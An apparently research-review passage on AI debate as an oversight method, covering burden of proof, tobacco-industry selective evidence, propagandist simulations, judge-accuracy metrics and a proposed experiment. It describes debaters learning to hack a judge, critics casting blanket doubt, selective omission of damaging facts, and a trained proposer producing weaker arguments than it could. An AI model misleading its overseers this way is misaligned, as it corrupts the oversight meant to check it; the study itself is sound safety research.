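Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, reach a similar conclusion about lawsuits, and add that a default can bring about the conditions that justify it. In one of their examples, a patient with limited evidence sues a doctor, who can present more evidence at some cost. If the court presumes negligence, a careful doctor will produce records, so a doctor who produces none was probably negligent. A court that presumes care learns little from missing records, because even a careful doctor has no reason to produce them.

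In their model, a judge can avoid the worse outcome by announcing during the trial how they will rule if they hear nothing more, as German civil judges may do. A debate judge could announce a provisional verdict after each round. But if the judge announced 83% confidence, Alice would also learn how little doubt she needs to create.

These results give limited guidance for self-play, where both debaters are copies of one model and neither is generally better informed. Pesendorfer (2006) suggests another criterion in *The War of Information*, that the burden of proof should favor the side for whom providing information takes more effort. Raising a doubt often takes less effort than answering it, which would favor the proposer. But when an argument is obfuscated, most of the effort goes into finding the flaw, which would favor the critic.

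*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares hearing two opposing sides with letting the arbitrator investigate alone. Hearing both sides works better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because a well-placed burden of proof lets the arbitrator learn from contests that seem inconclusive.

How much proof to demand depends on what the verdict is for. The court in Demougin and Fluet's model aims to make doctors careful, so it wants careless doctors to lose much more often than careful ones. The difference between those two rates is largest if the court ignores the doctor's reputation and rules against the doctor whenever the evidence is more likely under carelessness than under care. Training a proposer depends on a similar difference, between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. By this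 reasoning, a judge used only for training should set aside its prior beliefs and not demand 80% confidence. People who plan to act on the verdict may still want to use their prior beliefs and a higher standard.

### How the tobacco industry used genuine research

The best-known case of doubt as a strategy began in December 1953, when the heads of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *Conspiring to Fight Science* describes how the press had begun to report mounting evidence against smoking, and the companies turned to public relations for help. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, convinced them that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

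In 1954, tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. That year it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable research and questioned the rest. The aim is explicit in a 1969 proposal from the records of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, which reads "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew.

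Some of the research that the tobacco industry supported was sound. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry could use his work to suggest that something other than cigarettes explained the disease. Anyone who checked Hueper's findings would have found them correct, just as a debate judge can verify a true claim that doesn't settle the question.

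The industry also funded its own studies and published only the favorable results. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal documents to examine lawyers' role in choosing research projects. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* describes how companies went further, concealing what they knew about the addictiveness of nicotine and the toxicity of their products.

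Cigarettes were already on sale, so the companies benefited for as long as the question seemed open. Their research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until a 1998 legal settlement ordered it dissolved. But we can't tell from history alone how much selective research delayed regulation because, as Weatherall and colleagues point out, smoking was also part of the culture and the industry made large political contributions.

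### Simulating the selective sharing of real results

Weatherall and colleagues used simulations to isolate the effect of selection. In their model, scientists compare treatment A, which works 50% of the time, with a new treatment B, which works slightly more often. The scientists don't know whether B is slightly better or worse than A. In each round, those who favor B test it several times, share the results with some or all of the other scientists, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

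Policymakers run no tests and hear from some or all of the scientists, depending on the simulation. They start out skeptical, with an average confidence of 25% that B is better. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shares with the policymakers only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded. All of these results are real, and nobody interferes with the scientists.

To see why this works, suppose that 20 scientists each test B ten times and that B succeeds 55% of the time. A policymaker considers only the number of successes minus the number of failures. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a balance of +1. By chance, about 26% of studies have more failures than successes, with an average balance of −3. The propagandist can share about five of these in each round, with a combined balance of −15.8.

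| Scientists the policymaker hears | Balance from scientists | Balance from propagandist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | −15.8 | −10.8 |
| 10 | +10 | −15.8 | −5.8 |
| 16 | +16 | −15.8 | +0.2 |
| 20 | +20 | −15.8 | +4.2 |

A policymaker who hears from half of the scientists therefore becomes more confident in the wrong answer each round. This happens partly because policymakers count a study twice if they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. If they ignored repeats, hearing from ten scientists would give a total of about +2. The propagandist was also weaker in the simulations without double counting, though selective sharing still had an effect.

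The simulations covered groups of 4 to 50 scientists, with 1,000 runs per setting. In many settings, all the scientists became convinced that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse. The propagandist did best when the treatments were similar, the studies were small and each policymaker heard from few scientists. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist if policymakers didn't listen to more of them, because it produced more misleading results to share. Larger studies helped policymakers a great deal because fewer of them were misleading. In the example above, studies of 100 patients would reduce the share of misleading studies from 26% to about 13%, and studies of 1,000 would reduce it to less than 0.1%.

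Weatherall and colleagues also gave the propagandist money to run studies, and the best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. If B works 55% of the time, a single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly show that it is better. Splitting that study into 1,000 studies of one patient each would produce about 450 failures that the propagandist could publish. Debates that rely on short quotations may have a similar weakness, because dividing a long text into small pieces creates more pieces that mislead.

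Another version replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist picked two results at random, and often much more slowly. Giving debaters equal space could slow a judge in the same way, which is enough for Alice if the debate ends before the judge reaches 80%.

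The policymakers resemble a frozen judge because they don't allow for how the propagandist chose the evidence. However, the simulations have no opponent who has seen all the results and can reply to the propagandist, as Bob could in a debate. The propagandist also follows a fixed strategy and isn't trained. The simulations show that selecting real results can be enough to mislead, but not that a trained debater would learn to do it or that an opponent would fail to stop it.

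### What the remedies cost an honest critic

In mathematics debates, a wrong solution often loses if the judge remains in doubt, so Bob, the critic, has the most to gain from raising unjustified doubt. Allowing draws would reduce that gain. If a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, Bob gets half as much for leaving the question open as for winning, but still more than for admitting that Alice is right. An honest Bob also gets only half the reward when he knows that an obfuscated argument is wrong but can't find the flaw, while Alice gets the other half for a wrong answer. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

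The rules could instead require Bob to defend his own answer, so that he can't win just by attacking Alice's. Some evidence suggests that a clear position from the critic helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that when debates about code and logic helped, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance.

However, an honest critic often knows that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Bob may find an input that breaks a program but be unable to write a program that works. Kenton and colleagues think that convincing a judge of the true solution is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes. Alice could also raise doubts about any answer Bob gives. In the picture experiments, critics that had to name a class often named the same one as the proposer, so neither side had a reason to reveal useful evidence.

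A less demanding rule would have Bob state the probability that Alice's answer is right, as the estimator does in prover-estimator debate. He could then express a modest doubt honestly, and he would lose reward for exaggerating it, provided that someone can eventually check the claim.

Shifting the burden of proof to Bob would stop him from winning with vague objections. But an honest Bob would then lose whenever he couldn't prove that an argument contained a mistake, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

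### When doubt should win

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question, and then the doubter should win. If Alice claims that a drug saves lives based on a trial with ten patients, Bob may have no better evidence, but he is right to say that the trial is too small. If training never rewarded him for saying so, Alice would learn to claim more than her evidence supports.

A better remedy may be to make debaters say how many results they chose from. In the example with 20 hospitals, Bob's trial had made the judge 83% confident that the drug raises deaths. If it does, about seven hospitals should still show no rise. If ten show no rise, the judge's confidence should fall to 66%, and the judge would be right to leave the drug in use. If only seven show no rise, it should climb to 93%. Alice can truthfully name a hospital with no rise in either case, so the judge needs the full count to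 tell whether her doubt is justified.

An honest critic can state such a count even under a strict length limit. But the judge needs a way to verify it, and debaters can still argue about which hospitals to include. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could also give less weight to evidence that someone may have filtered, but they warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave groups permanently divided.

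## Measuring whether winning still tracks truth after training

A critic wins more often if it learns either to find real errors or to cast doubt on every solution, so a rising win rate can't show which it has learned. To find out, experimenters need to use questions with known answers and compare the verdicts with those answers.

### Why win rates reveal so little

When one model plays both sides of a debate with assigned answers, it wins exactly half the time, no matter how much it learns. A proposer's win rate against a critic can change, but it can also stay the same while both improve. The table shows the proposer's win rate in an invented example.

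| | Early critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|
| Early proposer | 60% | 40% |
| Late proposer | 80% | 60% |

Matches between the current versions alone give 60% at both the start and the end of training. The other two matches show that both debaters improved. Kenton and colleagues used matches between earlier and later versions to estimate when their debaters had stopped learning.

Such comparisons need many matches. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains simulated badminton players through self-play, notes that a win rate near 50% over 200 rallies is uncertain by about ±7 percentage points.

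Researchers often summarize these matches with a single rating for each debater, such as an Elo rating. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that this works only if the difference between two players' ratings determines how they perform against each other. Debate may not meet this condition, because wins could form a cycle that no set of ratings can describe. For example, a debater that makes many claims might beat one that argues a single point carefully, but lose to a specialist in exposing false claims. The specialist might then lose to the careful debater, which makes no false claims to expose.

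In games like this, a model that trains only against its latest opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites reports of this in the computer game StarCraft II, and of training against all previous players instead. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Elo ratings depend heavily on which players take part. Ratings from separate debate experiments therefore aren't comparable.

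Even a perfect measure of skill at winning would not show whether the right side wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that all critics have the same worst-case number of losses, because a proposer may give an answer in every round that no reply can overturn, and the critic then loses every round whatever it does. That number therefore can't be used to tell an excellent critic from a useless one. The paper also gives an example in which the protocol makes many mistakes if the debaters minimize their worst-case losses, but few if they minimize regret, meaning how far they fall short of the best they could have done.

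Evaluators should compare a critic's win rate with the share of debates it deserved to win. If 30% of the proposer's answers are wrong and the critic wins 60% of debates, at least half of its wins are against correct answers.

### Measures that use the true answers

The table compares five measures and the kinds of debate they suit.

| Measure | What it captures | Assigned sides | Proposer chooses its answer |
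|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the truth | Suitable | Misleading alone |
| Proposer accuracy | Share of the proposer's answers that are correct | Not applicable | Main measure |
| Honest advantage | How much better a debater does when arguing for the truth | Suitable | Requires a separate test with assigned answers |
| Win rate against earlier versions | Whether a debater has become better at winning | Shows skill only | Shows skill only |
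| Skill slope | How much judge accuracy changes as debaters become more skilled | Suitable | Needs proposer accuracy as well |

When experimenters assign the sides, one debater always defends the right answer, so judge accuracy equals the honest side's win rate. At 77% accuracy, the honest side wins 77% of debates and the dishonest side 23%, a 54-point advantage. Experimenters can compare these figures throughout training because they control which answers the debaters defend.

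When the proposer chooses its answer, judge accuracy can rise just because the proposer is right more often. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give the example of a judge that believes whatever the AI says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be right about the same share. It would still be useless for training because it would reward wrong answers as much as right ones.

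Proposer accuracy avoids this problem but doesn't show whether people could rely on the verdicts. It also depends on how good the proposer was before training, so experimenters need to compare it with the accuracy of a proposer trained without a critic.

Experimenters calculate the skill slope by testing several versions of a debater. If judge accuracy rises from 72% to 76% as the debater's win rate against a fixed set of opponents rises from 30% to 70%, the slope is 1 point of accuracy for every 10 points of win rate. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that Arnesen and colleagues, who measured skill by win rates against other versions from training, found a significant upward slope only for debate.

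A slope describes only the skill levels the experiment covered. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose before it fell, so a line fitted to the early part would have predicted further improvement just before the decline.

### When the judge rejects too much

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Suppose a judge sees 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and the critic then trains against this judge until it can cast doubt on almost any answer.

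| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 450 of 500 (90%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 500 (20%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 69% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 95% |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Its formula uses the numbers of correct answers accepted (TP) and rejected (FN), and of wrong answers accepted (FP) and rejected (TN):

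MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Before training, this gives (450 × 400 − 100 × 50) / √(550 × 500 × 500 × 450), or 0.70. After training, it gives (200 × 490 − 10 × 300) / √(210 × 500 × 500 × 790), or 0.47.

People who act only on answers the judge accepts are better off, because 95% of those answers are now correct, but people who need a verdict on every answer are worse off, because the judge now rejects 300 correct ones.

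The training signal also weakens. GRPO divides differences in reward by the rewards' standard deviation. If all 1,000 answers were attempts at the same problem, and each earned 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, correct answers would have an average lead over incorrect ones of 1.41 before the critic's training and 0.93 afterwards. Training would then favor correct answers about a third less strongly. Both figures are exactly twice the MCC.

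Kenton and colleagues used a falling MCC as their sign that debaters were hacking the judge. They chose MCC because it reflects all four kinds of verdict and can detect a judge that has become too lenient or too strict. They also suggest that how fast MCC falls may matter more than its level. This could explain why a rebuttal nearly made up for a weakened judge, since MCC started lower than with the standard judge but fell at a similar rate.

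However, the coefficient can fall because the proposer has improved. If the judge still accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, but 900 of the 1,000 answers are now correct, the MCC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 even though the judge's accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. This effect would have been small in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the proposer's accuracy rose from about two thirds to three quarters. With the same acceptance rates, the MCC would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68. Reporting both acceptance rates alongside the MCC would show whether the judge had changed.

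### Scoring the incentive to be honest

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their benchmark around a version of the honest advantage that works for any protocol. They run each protocol twice on the same question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once for a false one. The agent score difference is:

log(judge's probability for the true answer) − log(judge's probability for the false answer)

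Each probability comes from the run in which the AI argued for that answer, so the two needn't add up to 100%. If the judge gives the true answer 80% in one run and the false answer 60% in the other, the score is about 0.29. A judge that believes everything gives both answers 100% and scores zero.

Their experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, five combinations of AI models and tools, and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithms in the results with a formula that equals twice the difference between the two probabilities. The table converts their scores to that difference.

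| Protocol | Average lead of the true answer |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone, no arguments | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 14 to 18 points |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest, but it beat a judge working alone by only 7 to 9 points. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the back-and-forth with the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

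The slope of the score against the AI's ability to persuade the judge was between 0.7 and 2.0 for debate and 12.1 for a single argument. A steep slope doesn't make a protocol the best one at current levels of skill. Each slope is based on only five combinations of models and tools.

The benchmark needs models to argue for a false answer when told to, and training may undermine this. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. A trained debater asked to defend a false answer might therefore produce a weaker argument than it could make, which would make the protocol look safer than it is. Average scores can also hide rare but serious failures, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend examining the worst cases too.

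### When a critic gives the judge something to use

These measures show whether debate helps but not why. To find out why, Elasky and colleagues studied debates on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the judge could see the whole question and the proposed answer. The critic read the answer, decided whether to agree with it, and explained its view. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer chose its own answer and argued for it.

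The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. They also read transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Task | Debater and judge | Macro-F1 gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
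| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped significantly in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. It made no clear difference in the last two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge often summarized what the critic had said, as if it were testimony.

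The judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. In the pairings that benefited, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed roughly the same. Adding a second consultant didn't help as much on the programming problems, so debate's advantage there wasn't simply a result of extra text. But with a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

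Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions also held or failed together, so the experiment can't show what happens when a strong critic faces a judge that doesn't check. More capable models might also do better for other reasons.

Some readers objected that a critic free to choose its own side is more like another grader than an opponent. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge could have done about as well by copying the critic's opinion. But a critic rewarded in training for defeating the proposer learns to object to almost everything, as Kenton and colleagues found. Its opinion then carries no information, and the judge has to evaluate its reasons instead. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether these judges could do that.

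Another objection was that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often. If half of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. In response, the team calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones. Debate still improved it by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

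### The missing experiment

To test whether style normalization removes persuasion or redirects it, experimenters would need to train one set of debaters on ordinary text and another on normalized text. The design below is for debates with assigned sides.

1. Write questions about collections of facts, such as the results of a drug trial, so that the complete list of relevant facts determines the right answer. The debaters see the whole list and the judge sees none of it.
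2. Start both sets of debaters from the same model, with the same questions, frozen judge and length limit. For one set, a separate program without access to the fact list rewrites every speech before the judge reads it.
3. After training, have the judge evaluate both sets of debaters in both formats. Include the untrained model to show what training changed.
4. Have auditors who don't know how a debater was trained compare each speech and each whole debate with the fact list.

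Without the shared length limit, the experiment would confound the effects of tone and length. Experimenters should also check that the rewriter preserves claims. Recording the judge's answer before each debate, as Carro and colleagues did, would separate what the debate contributed from what the judge already believed.

The same number of training steps doesn't guarantee equal optimization pressure, because removing style differences can make some training methods optimize content more strongly. Experimenters could save versions of each debater throughout training, measure their win rates against the untrained model in the format they trained on, and compare versions with equal win rates. If debaters trained on normalized text never reach the higher win rates of those trained on unnormalized text, style was probably an important way to win.

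The table gives invented figures for judge accuracy. The missing figure decides whether normalization helped.

| Debaters trained on | Judge reads ordinary text | Judge reads normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 74% | 78% |
| Normalized text | 76% | ? |

The first row shows that normalizing the speeches after training raises accuracy by 4 points. If the missing figure is 76%, the debaters' adaptation has removed 2 of those points, but normalization is still worthwhile. If it is 70%, adaptation has lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the judge would have done better reading ordinary speeches from debaters trained without normalization.

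Judge accuracy alone can't show how the debaters adapted, so the auditors would also count the damaging facts each debater left out and check whether its opponent supplied them. They could compute a selection score like that of Giannouris and colleagues for both the speeches and the whole debate. The table shows how to interpret the results, with the 74% from the example as the threshold.

| Result | Damaging facts left out, compared with ordinary training | Judge accuracy with normalized training and text |
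|---|---|---|
| Removal | No more | 74% or higher |
| Harmless redirection | More | 74% or higher |
| Harmful redirection | More | Below 74% |

Accuracy could also fall below 74% without any increase in omissions. The debaters might have turned to framing or false claims, or the rewriter might have removed something the judge needed. The auditors should therefore also record false claims, changes to the question and which subclaims the debaters dispute. They could report removal only if none of these tactics had increased either.

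Experimenters could test whether an omission caused a wrong verdict by showing the judge the missing facts and asking again. If the judge then gives the right answer, the omission probably mattered. If not, the judge may have misunderstood the evidence, and a more thorough opponent might not have helped.

With accuracy near 75%, the experiment would need about 1,800 independent debates per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. It would also need several training runs per condition, because debaters can learn different tactics in different runs. In a second version, the proposer would choose its answer, and the main measure would be proposer accuracy.

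A pilot that takes less compute could use best-of-N, as Arcadia Alignment did. A model would write 50 speeches for the same side of a question, and the judge would score each one before and after normalization. If the highest-scoring normalized speeches left out more damaging facts than the highest-scoring originals, that would be an early warning of redirection. Finding no such difference would be less informative, because training can find tactics that best-of-N misses.
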